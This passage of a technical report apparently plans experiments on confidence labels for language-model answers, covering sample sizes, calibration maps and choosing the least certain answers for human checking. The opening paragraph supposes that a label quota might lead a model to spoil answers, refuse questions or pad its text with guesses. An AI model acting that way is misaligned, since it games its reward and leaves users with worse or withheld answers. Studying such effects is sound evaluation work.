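In a separate run, the tester should tell the model about the quota before it answers. Comparing these answers with the original ones would show whether the quota leads the model to spoil answers, refuse questions or pad its text with guesses. The check has to cover several kinds of question, because a pilot on one kind can miss a problem that appears on another. Tan and colleagues trained a small model with a reward for right answers plus a logarithmic penalty on its confidence. Its accuracy on one set of easy mathematics problems was 93.9%, close to the 95.4% it reached when trained on correctness alone. On another set,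 training with the same reward brought accuracy down from 53.1% to almost zero.

Finally, the experiment should apply the quota and the map, both unadjusted, to an easier batch and a harder one. The map needs this test too, because in the earlier example of a harder batch, a map fitted to output 0.8 for every answer would have an ECE of 0.16, the same as the fixed quota. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that the direction of the change in difficulty also matters, since maps fitted on hard problems did more harm on ordinary ones than maps fitted on ordinary problems did on hard ones.

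### How many answers?

To estimate the accuracy q under a label to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, the experiment needs about

n = 1.96² · q(1 − q) / m²

answers with that label. For an accuracy near 80% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or 246 answers. If the label covers only 10% of answers, the model must label 2,460 answers in total to produce them. The rarest label sets the size of the experiment, and more so if its accuracy is near 50%, where the estimate is noisiest.

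| Label in the running example | Expected accuracy | Answers needed with the label | Share | Answers needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.9 | 139 | 60% | 232 |
| Medium | 0.7 | 323 | 30% | 1,077 |
| Low | 0.5 | 385 | 10% | 3,850 |

Small studies can't measure a label's accuracy precisely enough to test a quota. Sánchez's test on financial documents collected 123 answers per model, so a label with a 10% share would have covered about 12 of them. If the label's accuracy were near 80%, the margin of error would have been 23 points.

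Comparing the quota with the software can take fewer answers, because both arms label the same ones. For the model with a hidden order, about 160 answers give an 80% chance of detecting the full difference of 0.036 at the 5% significance level. If the model achieved only a quarter of that difference, the experiment would need about 2,400. About 2,500 answers, or 25 batches of 100, is therefore a reasonable minimum for one model at one level of difficulty. Adding an easier and a harder set raises the minimum to about 7,500.

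These figures assume that answers are right or wrong independently. Answers to questions on one topic are often right or wrong together, which makes each extra answer less informative. If ten answers in a batch share a label and the correlation between any two is 0.1, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1, from 2,460 to about 4,700. Mixing topics within each batch reduces the problem, and the analysis should treat each batch, rather than each answer, as the independent unit.

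### When people can check only a set number of answers

Using a fixed share to choose which answers to check needs no such experiment to justify it. If a team has time to check ten answers out of every hundred, it can pick them using a relative label such as "least certain tenth", without a probability or a recalibration map.

In the running example, the ten least certain answers contain five errors on average, while ten answers picked at random would contain two. Li and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, with a stronger model instead of human checkers. They sent a model's 100 to 400 least confident answers to GPT-4o for revision. For the same number of revisions, using ConfTuner's labels instead of the untrained model's raised accuracy by up to 9.3% on multi-step questions and up to 5.5% on questions about misconceptions.

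The obvious alternative is a fixed cut-off, such as checking every answer with a confidence below 80%, but this makes the workload hard to predict. Shen used science questions to choose a cut-off for each of five models, aiming for an error rate of at most 20% among unchecked answers, and then applied the cut-offs to questions about misconceptions. One model's cut-off would have sent 86% of its answers for checking, while the other four would have sent less than 5%. All five models also exceeded the 20% error limit, by 1 to 31 percentage points.

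A fixed share keeps the workload steady but does not limit errors among the answers that nobody checks. In the harder batch described earlier, the least certain tenth again contains about five errors, but 31 remain among the other 90 answers, compared with 15 in the ordinary batch. A team that needs a limit on errors has to let the share vary. Shen's method for this uses 200 answered questions to find a cut-off that keeps the error rate below 20% with 95% confidence. It allowed Qwen2.5-14B to answer 99.8% of science questions unchecked, but only 43.6% of questions about misconceptions. For 19 of the 22 combinations of model and task, it found no acceptable cut-off.

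If a quota sends the least certain tenth of answers to be checked, that tenth should come from all the waiting answers rather than from each batch separately, provided that confidence scores are comparable across batches. Suppose one batch has 100 answers that each have a 0.9 chance of being right, and a harder batch has 100 that each have a 0.5 chance. Checking ten from each batch finds about six errors, while checking the 20 least certain overall finds about ten.

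Probabilities are needed again when some errors cost more than others. An answer with a 10% chance of a $1,000 mistake has an expected cost of $100, and one with a 50% chance of a $100 mistake has an expected cost of $50. The team should check the first answer, even though it is much less likely to be wrong.
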